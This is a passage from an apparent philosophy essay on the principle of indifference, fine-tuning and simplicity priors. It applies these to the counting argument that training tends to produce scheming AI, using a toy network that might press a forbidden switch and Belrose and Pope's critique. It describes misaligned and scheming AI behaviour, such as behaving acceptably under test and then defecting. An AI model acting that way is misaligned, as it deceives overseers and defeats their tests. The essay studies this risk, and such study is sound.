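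### Where Huemer's rule runs out

Huemer concedes that his rule doesn't settle every case, because sometimes neither way of dividing the possibilities is prior to the other. The probability may then be indeterminate unless some other principle fixes it. Even for Sue's trip, the rule gives a clear answer only if she chose her speed freely. If she had exactly ninety minutes to reach a meeting and chose her speed to arrive on time, her intended duration would explain her speed.

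We may also not know what the basic level is. A chemist who believes in atoms would be indifferent over arrangements of atoms, and would have to start again after learning that atoms have parts. Huemer suggests using the most basic level we know of. When we discover a deeper one, we should revise our probabilities to what they would have been if we had known about it from the start. This isn't conditionalization, because the old prior didn't include the new level among its possibilities.

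If people disagree about which level is basic, Huemer recommends first applying indifference to their competing theories. In *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, Smithson recounts an example about emotions and political beliefs that tend to occur together. The emotions might cause the beliefs, the beliefs might cause the emotions, or the correlation might be a coincidence. Huemer gives each theory a probability of 1/3, then applies indifference within each theory at the level that theory treats as basic.

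But agreeing on a level doesn't tell us how to divide the probability within it. Huemer's flat density over c gives c = 1 a probability of zero, so no number of Bs could convince anyone that the process must always produce B. To avoid this, he considers giving 1/4 to "B is necessary", 1/4 to "B is impossible" and 1/2 to a flat density over chances. After a single B, the probability of another B is then 5/6, which he calls "scarcely believable".

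Smithson uses the same freedom to argue against the rule. On one hypothesis, the process always has the same unknown chance of producing B. On another, it has an unknown chance up to the eighth run and no chance afterwards. Eight Bs are equally likely on both hypotheses, so observing them can't favour either. Suppose we give each of these a prior probability of 1/3, and give the remaining 1/3 to a catch-all hypothesis under which past runs are irrelevant and both results are equally likely. After eight Bs, the probability of a ninth is about 0.45, rather than the 0.9 that the first hypothesis alone would give. If B means "the system behaved acceptably", the process in the second hypothesis resembles a scheming AI.

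Singling out the eighth run in advance seems contrived, but explanatory priority doesn't account for the problem, since both hypotheses are about the laws that govern the process. The objection depends on one hypothesis being simpler or more natural than the other.

Bradley (2020) argues in *Naturalness as a Constraint on Priors* that Huemer was tacitly relying on naturalness. He takes the most natural properties to be the fundamental ones on which everything else depends, perhaps those of fundamental physics. Explaining pain by the state of the brain is a step towards these properties. He thinks natural properties should constrain our priors, but he doesn't insist on indifference over them.

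He tests this on squares with sides between 1 and 2 metres. If all lengths are equally likely, the probability that a side is longer than 1.5 metres is 1/2. If all areas between 1 and 4 square metres are equally likely, that probability is (4 − 2.25)/3, or about 0.58. Bradley finds it plausible that length is more basic than area, but calls this "far from certain". Smithson likewise doubts that Huemer's rule clearly settles a similar puzzle about cubes. Bradley suggests that rationality may only limit us to a range of priors, which here might run from 0.5 to 0.58.

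### Collins's rule

*The Teleological Argument* (Collins 2009) restricts indifference in another way, as part of an argument about cosmic fine-tuning. If we have no reason to prefer one value of a variable to another, equal ranges of the variable get equal probability, but only if the variable is natural, meaning that it occurs in the simplest formulation of the relevant area of physics. The rule also needs a comparison range, which raises further problems.

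For example, suppose that the constant G in Newton's law of gravity could be anything between 0 and 1 in some unit. Indifference over G gives a probability of 1/4 that G is below 1/4, but indifference over the square root of G gives the same outcome a probability of 1/2. Writing the law in terms of the square root would require squaring it every time, so Collins's rule favours G. The rule doesn't help with Sue, because speed and duration both occur in the simplest equation for her trip.

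Collins defends the rule partly by arguing that we need something like it. He argues that we should have assigned a probability of 1/20 to each face of the first twenty-sided die ever made, although nobody had seen one rolled. Ben Wallis replies in his blog post *Robin Collins' restricted principle of indifference* that here, as with an ordinary die, we rely on what we already know about how symmetrical objects fall.

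Wallis also objects that the rule gives zero probability to any exact value of a continuous variable, even though one of those values must be correct. This objection is weak, because an event with probability zero can still happen. A dart with an infinitely fine tip must land somewhere on the board, although the probability of hitting any given point is zero.

His objection about timing is more serious. He imagines an observer at the big bang who knows no physics and wonders whether the universe will permit life. The observer's only variable is "yes or no", so indifference gives 1/2. Later the observer works out the physics, applies the rule to the constants and gets a tiny number. Wallis reports Collins's reply that the observer should apply the rule again at the later time. But the observer must then discard the earlier probability instead of updating it, as Huemer's chemist does on discovering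 that atoms have parts. A prior over AI goals could be replaced in the same way if somebody finds a better variable.

### A network with eight settings

A toy network lets us apply both rules to an AI. It watches a red light and a blue light, each of which is on (1) or off (0), and it can press a switch that its designers want it to leave alone. It has three weights, a, b and c, each of which is 0 or 1. Its output is

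a × (b × red + c × blue),

and it presses the switch whenever the output is above zero. If a is 0, the network never presses the switch, whatever b and c are, which accounts for four of the eight settings. If a is 1 but b and c are both 0, it also never presses. Each of the other three settings produces a different behaviour.

| Behaviour | Number of settings | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Never presses | 5 | Leave the switch alone (aligned) |
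| Presses when the red light is on | 1 | Press the switch (misaligned) |
| Presses when the blue light is on | 1 | Press the switch (misaligned) |
| Presses when either light is on | 1 | Press the switch (misaligned) |

Indifference over weights gives alignment a probability of 5/8. Indifference over the four behaviours gives 1/4, and indifference over the two goals gives 1/2.

The disagreement persists even when everyone conditionalizes correctly on the same evidence. Suppose somebody tests the network with only the red light on and it leaves the switch alone. That rules out two of the misaligned behaviours. The probability of alignment rises to 5/6 for someone who started with weights, to 1/2 for someone who started with behaviours, and to 3/4 for someone who started with goals and divided the misaligned half equally among its three behaviours.

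Huemer's rule seems to favour the weights. The network computes its output from them, so they help cause everything it does, much like the physical states in his brain example. Indifference over the weights gives a probability of 5/8.

Collins's rule is harder to apply, because it was designed for physics. Its nearest equivalent here would be indifference over the variables in the simplest formula for the network. The formula above contains a, b and c. But we could write p for a × b and q for a × c, and describe exactly the same behaviour as

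p × red + q × blue.

This formula is shorter and has only two variables. Each can be 0 or 1, so there are four combinations, one for each behaviour, and alignment gets a probability of 1/4. Someone could defend the longer formula on the grounds that it describes the network as built, while the shorter one describes only what the network does. But then we need to decide which description matters before we can use simplicity to choose the variable.

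Huemer's rule also faces a complication. The weights explain each output because they cause it, but developers choose the weights because of the outputs they produce. If a developer has already rejected every setting that presses the switch in a red-light test, the desired behaviour helps explain why the network has its weights, just as Sue's aim of arriving on time helps explain her speed.

### Do goals explain behaviour?

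Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope use Huemer's rule to attack the counting argument for expecting scheming. According to that argument, many different goals could lead an AI to scheme, while a non-scheming AI needs a fairly specific goal, so training will probably produce a schemer. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), they reject the principle of indifference altogether, partly because it gives contradictory answers. For readers who want to keep a restricted version of the principle, they also argue against what they call goal realism. Belrose later explained that combining goal realism with Huemer's rule would be the most plausible way to save the counting argument.

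According to goal realism, an AI has an underlying goal that explains its behaviour. Belrose and Pope quote Carlsmith's description of how some writers imagine this: the AI has a "goal slot" and a separate "goal-achieving engine", and changing what is in the slot redirects the engine. According to goal reductionism, the AI just learns many habits that different situations trigger. People may find it useful to say that the AI has a goal, but this only summarizes its habits. If reductionism is right, goals don't explain behaviour, so Huemer's rule forbids indifference over them. The dispute between realism and reductionism resembles the one about whether chances explain events or merely summarize them.

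One argument for reductionism is that a goal slot would be inefficient. An engine that could pursue any goal would have to keep information that is useless for its current one, and couldn't use shortcuts that work only for that goal. Training a whole network for one task usually works better than joining reusable modules. This is evidence against a perfectly clean separation between goals and abilities, but the two might still be partly separate in an AI. Carlsmith's *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness* distinguishes the clean case from one in which goals and abilities are more tangled together. People are probably messy in this sense, yet we still explain why someone bought a ticket to New York by saying that they wanted to go there.

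Belrose and Pope also argue that an explicit objective inside a system needn't be the system's real goal. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation, and a classifier picks the one that looks least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If the model proposed enough plans, the planner might choose something odd, such as cleaning the operating room forever instead of operating. They don't expect the planner to hack its own server or blackmail the administrator, because the classifier learned only what distinguished safe plans from risky ones in past cases.

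The example shows that we can't predict what a system will do from the label on one of its parts. It gives less support to the claim that behaviour is basic, because the model's proposals and the classifier's scores together cause the final plan and are explanatorily prior to it on Huemer's criteria. This suggests that we should look at the mechanism, which includes the objective.

Their third example is a frog that snaps at flies. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine whether the frog is aiming at flies or at small black dots, because the two go together in its environment. Belrose and Pope reply that there doesn't have to be an exact fact about what the frog is aiming at. Evolution only had to produce a frog that behaves the right way in the situations it is likely to meet, which is easier than giving it an exact aim, and they think the same is true of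 training.

That answers Fodor's puzzle about frogs, but counting arguments for scheming are mainly about situations that training didn't cover. Suppose the toy network has only seen the red light. The setting that never presses and the setting that presses for blue have behaved identically so far, but it matters a great deal which one the designers have. A reductionist can describe the difference without mentioning goals, by saying that one setting would press if the blue light came on and the other wouldn't. Reductionism changes how we describe a scheming AI, but it doesn't make scheming less likely.

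In a footnote, Belrose and Pope give a more general reason to think that behaviour is more basic. They claim that an agent's goal can't change without a change in what it would do in some possible situation, so goals supervene on behaviour. Even if this is true, it doesn't show that behaviour explains goals. With the sun in a fixed position, a flagpole can't change height without a change in its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Huemer says only that some forms of supervenience involve explanatory priority.

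In the footnote, Belrose and Pope also consider whether goals might depend directly on the system's physical state. They doubt that the internal state is enough, because what a goal is about may depend on the surroundings. For example, if someone rewires the toy network's switch so that pressing it stops a runaway train, "never presses" is no longer the behaviour designers want, although no weight has changed. So even if we are indifferent over weights, we have to specify the environment before we can count the aligned settings.

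Readers have objected to both parts of the argument. A later reviewer of the essay called the attempt to eliminate goals or the principle of indifference "terrible greedy reductionism", but initially thought its comparison with overfitting was important. That comparison tests a count of behaviours against what networks learn. Another commenter pointed out that simpler functions correspond to more weight settings, so counting settings can favour behaviours that look rare on a list of functions. In the toy network, "never presses" is one of four behaviours but has five of the eight settings.

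Belrose and Pope are right that Huemer's rule excludes indifference over goals if goals only summarize behaviour. But excluding it doesn't necessarily make alignment more likely. In the toy network, moving from goals to behaviours lowers the probability from 1/2 to 1/4, but moving on to weights raises it to 5/8. Giving each of the three levels a probability of 1/3, as Huemer advises for disputes about levels, yields 11/24, or about 0.46. That result assumes there are exactly three candidates, and the way developers make an AI is an obvious fourth.

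### Training comes before the finished weights

Training comes before the finished weights and causes their values. By Huemer's criteria, it is therefore more basic than the weights and the behaviour and goals that depend on them. This is true even if goal realism is right and an AI has a goal slot, because training filled that slot. A prior over the slot's contents should therefore come from a prior over the ways training might go. Someone using Huemer's rule to save the counting argument would need a reason to start with goals instead of with whatever produced them.

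Bradley makes a similar point about his squares. Our expectations about a factory should depend on what its builders intended and how it makes things, so he sets the factory aside and considers a world containing only squares before asking whether length is more fundamental than area. An AI developer is much more like the factory than like that world, so ignoring its intentions and methods would give us a simpler problem than the one we wanted to solve.

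Suppose the toy network starts training with one of its eight settings, chosen uniformly at random. Only the red light comes on during training, and whenever the network presses the switch, the procedure sets b to 0. This corrects the setting that presses only for red. The setting that presses for either light turns into the one that presses only for blue, and the setting that starts out pressing only for blue never changes. Six of the eight starting points lead to a network that never presses, so the probability of alignment is 3/4.

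A different procedure might set a to 0 whenever the network presses. This corrects both settings that press for red, because no network presses when a is 0. The only misaligned network left is the one that started out pressing only for blue, so the probability of alignment is 7/8. Both procedures use the same data and produce networks that pass every red-light test, but one produces twice as many misaligned networks as the other.

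If we know which procedure the developers used, we don't need to assume indifference in this example. The equal probabilities for the starting points are physical chances set by the random-number generator, not a response to ignorance. Huemer himself relies on a version of the Principal Principle, the rule that our confidence in an event should match its chance when we know it. The probabilities of 3/4 and 7/8 follow from that rule and how each procedure works.

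If we don't know which of the two procedures the developers used, we could give each a probability of 1/2 and get 13/16. But this brings back the original difficulty, because someone who distinguished several versions of one procedure would get a different answer, and nobody has a complete list of the procedures that future developers might use. Usually, though, we know something about developers' reasons for their choices, which gives us grounds to favour some procedures over others. The principle of indifference applies only where we have no such grounds.

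Even if the code, the data and the random starting numbers determine a trained AI's weights, nobody could work out the result by hand, so we would be uncertain about it in the way we are uncertain about a distant digit of pi. We can give each of the ten possible digits a probability of 1/10 until somebody does the calculation, but a trained AI has no such agreed list of possibilities, and we would have to choose between listing weights, behaviours and goals. Running the training procedure, or a smaller version of it, gives us evidence about the result without requiring us to be indifferent over any of these.

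## Setting the limits of the space: the debate over cosmic fine-tuning

Choosing a variable doesn't settle its range. The toy network's weights could only be 0 or 1, but nobody knows how large a future AI's network might be or how many goals it might have. A region that fills half of one range may fill only a millionth of a wider one. Philosophers have studied this problem most closely in a debate about physics. The constants of nature, such as the strength of gravity, seem to lie in a small region that permits life, and whether this should surprise us depends on what other values they might have had.

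### The fine-tuning argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several examples of fine-tuning, including the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. If this force had been more than about 50 per cent stronger relative to electromagnetism, almost all hydrogen would have burned up in the very early universe. If it had been weaker by a similar amount, few elements other than hydrogen would have formed. Galaxies can form only if the cosmological constant, which describes the energy of empty space, is at most a few orders of magnitude above its actual value, yet theory leads physicists to expect a value at least 10^50 times larger. However, the physicist Fred Adams thinks a fairly wide range of constants would permit life.

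*The Argument from Cosmological Fine-Tuning* compares our situation to finding a combination lock wired to nuclear warheads, with every dial set within the tiny range that prevents an explosion. We would wonder whether somebody had set the dials on purpose. The fine-tuning argument applies this reasoning to the constants of physics. If they took their values by chance, life was extremely improbable. Life was much less improbable if a designer wanted it, or if there are many universes with different constants, since some would then permit life and observers could exist only in those. So the existence of life favours design or many universes over chance.

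Suppose, with invented figures, that someone gives design a prior of one in a million, and that life has a probability of 0.1 given design and 10^−10 given chance. Given that life exists, they should think design about a thousand times more likely than chance. This result depends almost entirely on the tiny probability of life given chance, which is calculated by dividing the width of the life-permitting range by the width of a comparison range, the wider set of values it is measured against.

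### What goes wrong on an infinite range

McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup (2001) object in *Probabilities and the Fine-Tuning Argument* that dividing the life-permitting range by the possible range has no legitimate result if the constants could take any value. Pruss (2003), who defends the fine-tuning argument, explains their objection in *Fine and Coarse Tuning, Renormalizability and Probabilistic Reasoning* with an imaginary constant K. Its actual value is 12.4, and life requires a value between 8.0 and 20.2. If K could be anything up to a million, spreading probability evenly over that range would give life a probability of at most 12.2/1,000,000, or 0.0000122.

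But if K could be any positive number, an even spread must give the same probability to the interval from 0 to 1, the interval from 1 to 2, and so on without end. As with the endless list of computer programs, no equal assignment adds up to 1, so the spread is called non-normalizable. This argument assumes countable additivity, a standard axiom under which the probability that one of an endless list of mutually exclusive outcomes occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities.

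We might try to avoid the problem by spreading probability evenly from 0 to some limit L and letting L grow, but McGrew and her co-authors noticed that the probability of every finite range then approaches zero. This is as true for a constant that must lie between 1.000 and 1.001 as for one that can lie anywhere between 0.001 and 10,000,000.

| Upper limit L | Probability of 1.000 to 1.001 | Probability of 0.001 to 10,000,000 |
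|---|---|---|
| 10^8 | 10^−11 | about 0.1 |
| 10^12 | 10^−15 | about 10^−5 |
| 10^20 | 10^−23 | about 10^−13 |
| No limit | 0 | 0 |

Nobody would call the second constant fine-tuned. Yet if a probability of zero makes the first constant remarkable, it makes the second just as remarkable. An argument from such a wide range is called a coarse-tuning argument. McGrew and colleagues considered it obviously bad and concluded that the fine-tuning argument, which has the same form, must be bad too.

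Colyvan and colleagues add that a zero probability causes a problem in the next step. The formula for the probability of design given life divides by the probability of life, so the result is undefined if that probability is zero. This problem arises only if life has probability zero overall. If design has a positive prior and would give life a positive probability, the formula works, but the probability of chance drops to zero and stays there. Someone who started out almost certain that there was no designer would then have to rule out chance completely, even for the constant that can go up to ten million.

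Colyvan and colleagues also doubt that anyone can choose a suitable finite range without begging the question. Allowing every logically possible value makes the range infinite, while allowing only values consistent with the actual laws and constants leaves just the actual value, with probability 1. A useful range has to be finite but large enough to make the life-permitting region look small, so they joke that the choice of range "needs to be fine tuned". For AI, the corresponding extremes are the set of all possible programs and the one system that a particular training run will produce.

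### Limiting the range to what we can assess

Robin Collins proposes a finite range. Craig (2023), in *A Fatal Objection to the Fine-Tuning Argument?*, explains that Collins compares the life-permitting values with all the values for which physicists can work out whether life would be possible, which he calls "epistemically illuminated". Collins defends this restriction by analogy with medical research. A vitamin trial might enrol only doctors and nurses at certain hospitals because researchers can easily keep track of them. This is legitimate as long as there is no reason to think that vitamins affect doctors and nurses differently from other people.

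The philosopher John Leslie uses a story about a fly to defend making the comparison locally. If a bullet hits the only fly on a large bare patch of wall, we suspect a marksman, even if flies cover the rest of the wall so thickly that a random shot there would probably hit one. Colyvan and colleagues reply that someone still has to choose where the local patch ends, and that the probability depends on that choice.

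A drawback of Collins's proposal, as Wallis points out in *Robin Collins' restricted principle of indifference*, is that the probability depends on how much physics we know. If physicists can assess values of K up to 1,000, the probability of life is 1.22 per cent. If better methods let them assess values up to a million, and they find no more values that permit life, the probability falls to about 0.001 per cent, even though neither the universe nor the values that permit life have changed.

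Epistemic probabilities normally change when we learn something, but we can predict this change. If we were sure that further research would only add lifeless values, we should lower the probability now. Taken to its end, this reasoning leads back to the infinite range that Collins wanted to avoid.

Collins's restriction carries a further risk for AI. The designs that researchers can assess are mostly networks that somebody trained for a purpose and kept because they worked. We have good reason to think that these differ from the rest of the design space, so they fail his own condition for a fair sample.

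### Accepting coarse-tuning

Pruss instead accepts the coarse-tuning argument. He imagines learning that a bomb will explode somewhere in the universe, but not where. The larger the universe, the less we need to worry about an explosion near Earth, and it would be very strange if our worry came back when we learned that the universe was infinite. Similarly, it is more surprising for a constant to fall in the life-permitting range as the comparison range widens, and it shouldn't stop being surprising when the comparison range is infinite. Craig reports that Collins makes a similar point.

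To formalize this, Pruss drops countable additivity and assumes only finite additivity, which lets us add the probabilities of any finite number of exclusive outcomes but not of an infinite list. This allows even distributions over all the positive numbers. Each finite interval has probability 0, and the whole range has probability 1. Some infinite regions have a probability in between, such as the set containing the first tenth of every unit interval, which has probability 1/10.

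He argues that countable additivity is less compelling than it looks. Additivity fails for the points on a line, since each point has probability zero but the whole line has probability 1, and he sees no good reason to insist on it for smaller infinities. Finite additivity has a better defence, since someone who violates it will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

Pruss concludes that infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number, can't make an even spread of probability work while countable additivity stays in place. He credits Timothy McGrew with the argument. If every unit interval has the same infinitesimal probability i, a wide range is more probable than a narrow one, so fine-tuning is more impressive than coarse-tuning. But the total is then i + i + i + …, and if we first group the intervals in pairs, it is 2i + 2i + 2i + ….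 The second sum is twice the first, although both are the probability of the whole range.

Finite additivity also has strange consequences. Suppose that the probability for each of two unrelated constants, J and K, is spread evenly over all positive numbers. If we learn the value of J, whatever it is, we must be certain that K is larger, because all the values up to J have a total probability of zero. By the same reasoning, we must be certain that J is larger if we learn K first. The order in which we learn the values therefore determines which constant we will be certain is larger, and we know this before we learn either one.

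Pruss considers a different problem more serious. Physicists could rewrite any law containing K in terms of another constant, C = e^(−K), which always lies between 0 and 1. An even spread over C can be normalized without special mathematics, but it gives completely different answers from an even spread over K.

| Range of K that permits life | Even spread over K | Even spread over C |
|---|---|---|
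| 1.000 to 1.001 | 0 | about 0.0004 |
| 0.001 to 10,000,000 | 0 | about 0.999 |

If we use C as the variable, the coarse-tuned constant is almost certain to permit life, as common sense suggests. But we could choose another variable that makes the narrow range almost certain too. Pruss admits he doesn't know how to solve this, though he suspects that the simplicity of a law should matter. Whether a range is infinite therefore depends on the variable, so we have to choose the variable before setting the limits.

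### Borrowing limits from physics

Barnes, in *A Reasonable Little Question*, argues that if the objection worked, it would damage ordinary physics as well. Many theories contain free parameters, meaning constants that the theory doesn't predict and physicists have to measure. To say how strongly some data D support a theory L with a free parameter α, we have to average over the values that α might have:

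P(D | L) = ∫ P(D | α, L) p(α | L) dα.

The term p(α | L) is a prior over the constant, so physicists who can't supply one can't test the theory in this way.

Suppose a theory fits some measurement only if its constant is between 4 and 5. If the constant could be anything from 0 to 10 and we spread probability evenly, the measurement has a probability of 1/10. A rival theory with no free parameters gives it 1/50, so the measurement favours the first theory by five to one. If the constant could instead be anything from 0 to 1,000, the measurement's probability on the first theory falls to 1/1,000, and the evidence favours the rival by twenty to one. So physicists do need priors over constants, but their conclusions can depend heavily on the range they choose.

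Barnes takes the limits from the theories themselves. Current theories can't describe a particle as heavy as the Planck mass, which would become its own black hole, so he uses the Planck mass as an upper limit for quantities with units of mass. For numbers without units, some of which have no upper limit, he rejects a uniform distribution. Physicists usually expect such numbers to be roughly 1, so he puts half of the probability below 1 and half above it, falling smoothly on each side. This distribution is normalizable even though the range is infinite.

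Barnes then multiplies three upper estimates of the probability of life-permitting values to get 10^−136: 10^−90 for the cosmological constant, 10^−33 for a constant that describes the Higgs field, and 10^−13 for three constants that help determine particle masses. These figures depend heavily on the choice of variable. Barnes spreads probability evenly over the square of the Higgs constant, but an even spread over the constant itself would raise its figure from 10^−33 to about 2 × 10^−17. This would raise the product by sixteen orders of magnitude, to about 10^−120, which is still small enough to support his conclusion.

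Barnes's limits mark where current theories stop working, which may not be where possible values end. He accepts this, and says that he is answering a "Little Question" about universes with our laws but different constants. The "Big Question" asks what to expect from all possible laws, and he thinks it is too hard to answer directly. The danger is that the universes that are easiest to study may not be representative. He replies that universes close to ours should be unusually friendly to life, so studying them should overstate how common life is. This assumes that life-permitting universes cluster around our own. He also notes that physicists have never found any laws that permit life without fine-tuning, but they have explored only a small part of the space of possible laws.

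Fumagalli (2025), in *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation*, reviews this debate and sides with the defenders. He thinks theory and evidence can often supply defensible limits, and that the life-permitting range looks very small under most of the limits proposed. Where no limits are available, he turns to newer theories of probability that use infinitesimals. He also argues that we shouldn't reject fine-tuning arguments just because the normalizability problem is unsolved, since similar problems affect widely used methods in cosmology and statistical mechanics.

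Fumagalli is right that working scientists can't wait for philosophers to settle every question about infinity. However, infinitesimals at most let us say that a narrow range is less probable than a wide one. They don't help us choose between K and C. Defensible limits help more, but we can defend them only given certain laws. Another critic, the philosopher John Norton, denies that a constant's actual value has a low probability just because a theory doesn't specify it.

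### What would a designer be indifferent about?

The argument also needs a probability for life-permitting constants given a designer, and here too philosophers disagree about what to treat as equally likely. Dorst and Dorst's *Splitting the (In)Difference* analyses a dispute between Jonathan Weisberg and Roger White. Both take for granted that life exists and ask whether the stringency of our laws is further evidence of design. Laws are stringent if only a tiny share of possible constants and starting conditions would allow life under them.

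In a simple example, there are two sets of laws, each with 100 possible settings of the constants. Under the lax laws, 50 settings permit life, while under the stringent laws only one does. Without a designer, each of the 51 life-permitting worlds is equally likely given that life exists, so the probability of stringent laws is 1/51. Weisberg assumes that a designer who wants life is also equally likely to choose any of the 51. Stringent laws then have the same probability with or without a designer, so finding them is not evidence for or against one.

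White's argument, as Dorst and Dorst reconstruct it, assumes that the designer is equally likely to choose either set of laws and then adjusts the constants to allow life. On that assumption, stringent laws have a probability of 1/2 given a designer, about 25 times their probability without one. Dorst and Dorst compare the designer to a novelist whose hero will overcome some challenge. Because the novelist controls the whole story, we have no particular reason to expect the challenge to be easy.

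Dorst and Dorst think that we should be unsure whether White or Weisberg is right, and should therefore average their answers. If we give White's assumption a weight of 10 per cent and Weisberg's 90 per cent, the probability of stringent laws given a designer is about 0.068, more than three times the 0.020 we get without one. Any positive weight on White's assumption raises the probability above 0.020, because Weisberg's assumption gives the same figure as having no designer. Even if we also give some weight to assumptions that rule out stringent laws, a weight on White's above 2/51, or about 4 per cent, is enough. For the actual universe, Dorst and Dorst use an estimate that one in 10^53 random settings would permit life, which lowers the weight needed to 2 in 10^53.

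An assumption with almost no weight can therefore dominate an average if it makes the evidence far more probable than the other assumptions do. The same can happen under the hypothesis that there is no designer. Suppose we give a weight of 10 per cent, under that hypothesis, to some unknown process that would make life equally likely under either set of laws. The probability of stringent laws without a designer then also rises to 0.068, and the evidence for design disappears. Dorst and Dorst find it implausible to treat the two cases alike, because without a designer nothing guarantees that life will appear under stringent laws. Their conclusion therefore depends on being almost certain about what to expect from an undesigned universe.

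### Where an AI design space ends

Part of the AI problem is easier than the cosmic one. Suppose we fix a network's architecture, meaning the number of its units and how they connect, and store each weight in 16 bits. Each weight then has 65,536 possible values, so a network with 1,000 weights has 65,536^1,000 possible settings, which is more than 10^4,816. Because this number is finite, we can give every setting the same positive probability and the total will be 1, so the objection from McGrew and colleagues doesn't apply.

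It does apply once we let the architecture vary, because for any network there is a larger one. We could try to avoid this by limiting their size. For simplicity, suppose there is one architecture for each number of weights up to a million. If all settings of all these networks are equally likely, about 99.998 per cent of the probability goes to networks with exactly a million weights, because each extra weight multiplies the number of settings by 65,536. If we raise the limit to two million, the same share goes to networks with exactly two million weights. A probability that is supposed to cover networks of every size therefore depends almost entirely on the largest ones we allow.

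Yudkowsky's space of minds that take a trillion bits or fewer to specify has the same feature. More than half of all strings of up to a trillion bits are exactly a trillion bits long. The limit makes the space finite, but if it were doubled, almost all the strings in the space would be new ones.

Without the limit, the acceptable share of designs depends on the order in which we count them. A physical constant doesn't have this problem, because the positive numbers have a standard order, and it is natural to widen the range from zero and see what the acceptable fraction approaches. Designs have no such order. Suppose infinitely many designs are acceptable and infinitely many are unacceptable. If we list the two kinds alternately, the acceptable share approaches 1/2. If we list 99 unacceptable designs before each acceptable one, it approaches 1/100, even though both lists contain every design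 exactly once. So the statement that only a tiny fraction of all possible designs is acceptable has no definite meaning until somebody specifies an order or a measure.

Goals raise the same difficulty. There are infinitely many goals of the form "make exactly n paperclips, whatever the consequences", one for each whole number n, and infinitely many of the form "make n paperclips if people ask for them, and otherwise leave everything alone". We can't compare the two kinds by counting, because each goal of the first kind can be paired with exactly one of the second, with none left over.

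A better way to limit the space is to start with the event we want to predict. If we want the probability that an AI built in the next ten years will be misaligned, we can ignore designs that nobody could build by then. The available chips, money and data set the limits, much as current theories do for Barnes. These limits are less arbitrary than a round number of bits, but they require a forecast of the hardware. Giving every design equal weight would also still put nearly all the probability on the largest designs. Unequal weights, such as a prior that favours simpler designs, can add up to 1 without any limit on size.

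The lamppost problem also applies to AI. A little question would be about a familiar architecture, such as the transformer, with only its weights varying, while the big question would also include architectures that nobody has invented. The little question is far easier to study, but researchers selected today's architectures because they learn well from data, so we may learn little from transformers about an AI that works differently.

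### Explaining an outcome and predicting one

The two arguments also go in opposite directions. A defender of the cosmic argument starts from the observation that life exists and infers a cause. The defender calculates how probable life would be if the constants had taken their values by chance, finds that the probability is tiny, and rejects chance. A defender of the narrow-target argument calculates how rarely an AI picked uniformly at random from the space of goals would be acceptable, and predicts that a real AI will probably be unacceptable. This prediction relies on treating the real AI's goals as if they were picked by chance, and defenders of the cosmic argument try to refute the same kind of assumption about the constants.

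Fumagalli observes that the cosmic argument doesn't require exact probabilities, only that life be far less probable by chance than on some other hypothesis. The narrow-target argument doesn't need an exact fraction either. If probability is spread evenly over possible goals, misalignment is almost certain whether one goal in 10^20 is acceptable or one in 10^100. But the argument does need that even spread to resemble the way an AI gets its goals.

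Applied to existing AI, the cosmic reasoning counts against the even spread. As Gyges noted, a large untrained network outputs nothing or noise, yet developers regularly train networks that write coherent English. Someone who found a trained network like this without knowing its history should conclude that its weights did not come from an even spread, just as someone who finds the dials correctly set suspects that somebody set them. Colyvan and colleagues similarly argue that if we don't know how probability is distributed over the constants, fine-tuning is at least as good evidence for a distribution concentrated on life-permitting values as for a designer.

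This reasoning rules out the even spread over weights as a description of what training produces. It leaves open how training divides its results between aligned and scheming systems, since both would write coherent English.

The cosmic fine-tuning argument tries to establish that the universe has a designer, and that designer's purposes are unknown, so we can't check whether Weisberg or White guessed correctly. AI systems certainly have designers, and we can find out a good deal about what those designers want and how they choose between designs. However, AI developers have much less control than the designer in the cosmic debate. Dorst and Dorst define their designer as both able and determined to make life, so the probability of life given such a designer is 1. Developers may fully intend to build an aligned AI and still fail, so knowing their intentions isn't enough to determine the probability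 that they will succeed.

Colyvan and colleagues allow that a fine-tuning argument might work if physics supplied a probability distribution over the constants, but no established theory does so, and we have only one universe to observe. For AI, the training procedure supplies a distribution over finished networks, which researchers can estimate by running the procedure many times. They still have to judge how well the results carry over to larger systems that nobody has trained yet.

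## Weighting designs by simplicity instead of equally

If every design counts equally, the answer depends on the largest design we allow, and without a limit the probabilities don't add up to 1. A simplicity prior avoids both problems by giving less weight to designs that take longer to describe. Ray Solomonoff proposed the best-known version in 1964. It gives each hypothesis a weight of about 2^−n, where n is the number of bits in the shortest computer program that expresses it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 30-bit hypothesis gets about a millionth of the weight of a 10-bit one.

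### Why the weights add up

The weight 2^−n is the probability that coin flips produce a particular n-bit program, if we stop flipping as soon as the program is complete. If no complete program is also the beginning of a longer one, each sequence of flips produces at most one program, so the weights of all the programs can't add up to more than 1. Some sequences may never produce a working program, which leaves the total below 1, but we can scale the weights up to sum to 1.

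Suppose the codes for an endless list of designs are 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1. All the designs after the twentieth share a probability of about one in a million, so it hardly matters whether the list stops there. The order of the list doesn't matter either, because positive numbers with a finite total add up to the same total in any order.

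Weighting by simplicity lets us compare the two infinite families of paperclip goals that we couldn't compare by counting. Suppose that, for every n, "make n paperclips if people ask for them, and otherwise leave everything alone" takes ten more bits to specify than "make exactly n paperclips, whatever the consequences". The reckless family then gets 1,024 times the weight of the careful one, but this ratio depends entirely on the assumed ten-bit difference.

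Any prior over an endless list of designs must give some more weight than others, since at most a thousand can have a probability of one in a thousand or more. Almost all very long descriptions must therefore get very little weight. But this doesn't determine how quickly the weights should fall, or whether a 10-bit design should get more weight than a 30-bit one.

### A prior over every describable number

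Pruss (2019), in *A way forward on the normalizability problem for the Fine-Tuning Argument*, uses a related idea for a physical constant that could be any real number. The procedure is to pick symbols at random from a mathematical language until an "end" symbol comes up, discard the result unless it describes exactly one probability distribution over the real numbers, such as "the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3.7", and then draw the constant from that distribution. The overall prior is a weighted average of all the distributions that the language can describe. The weights add up to 1, so the average is a probability distribution even though the range is infinite.

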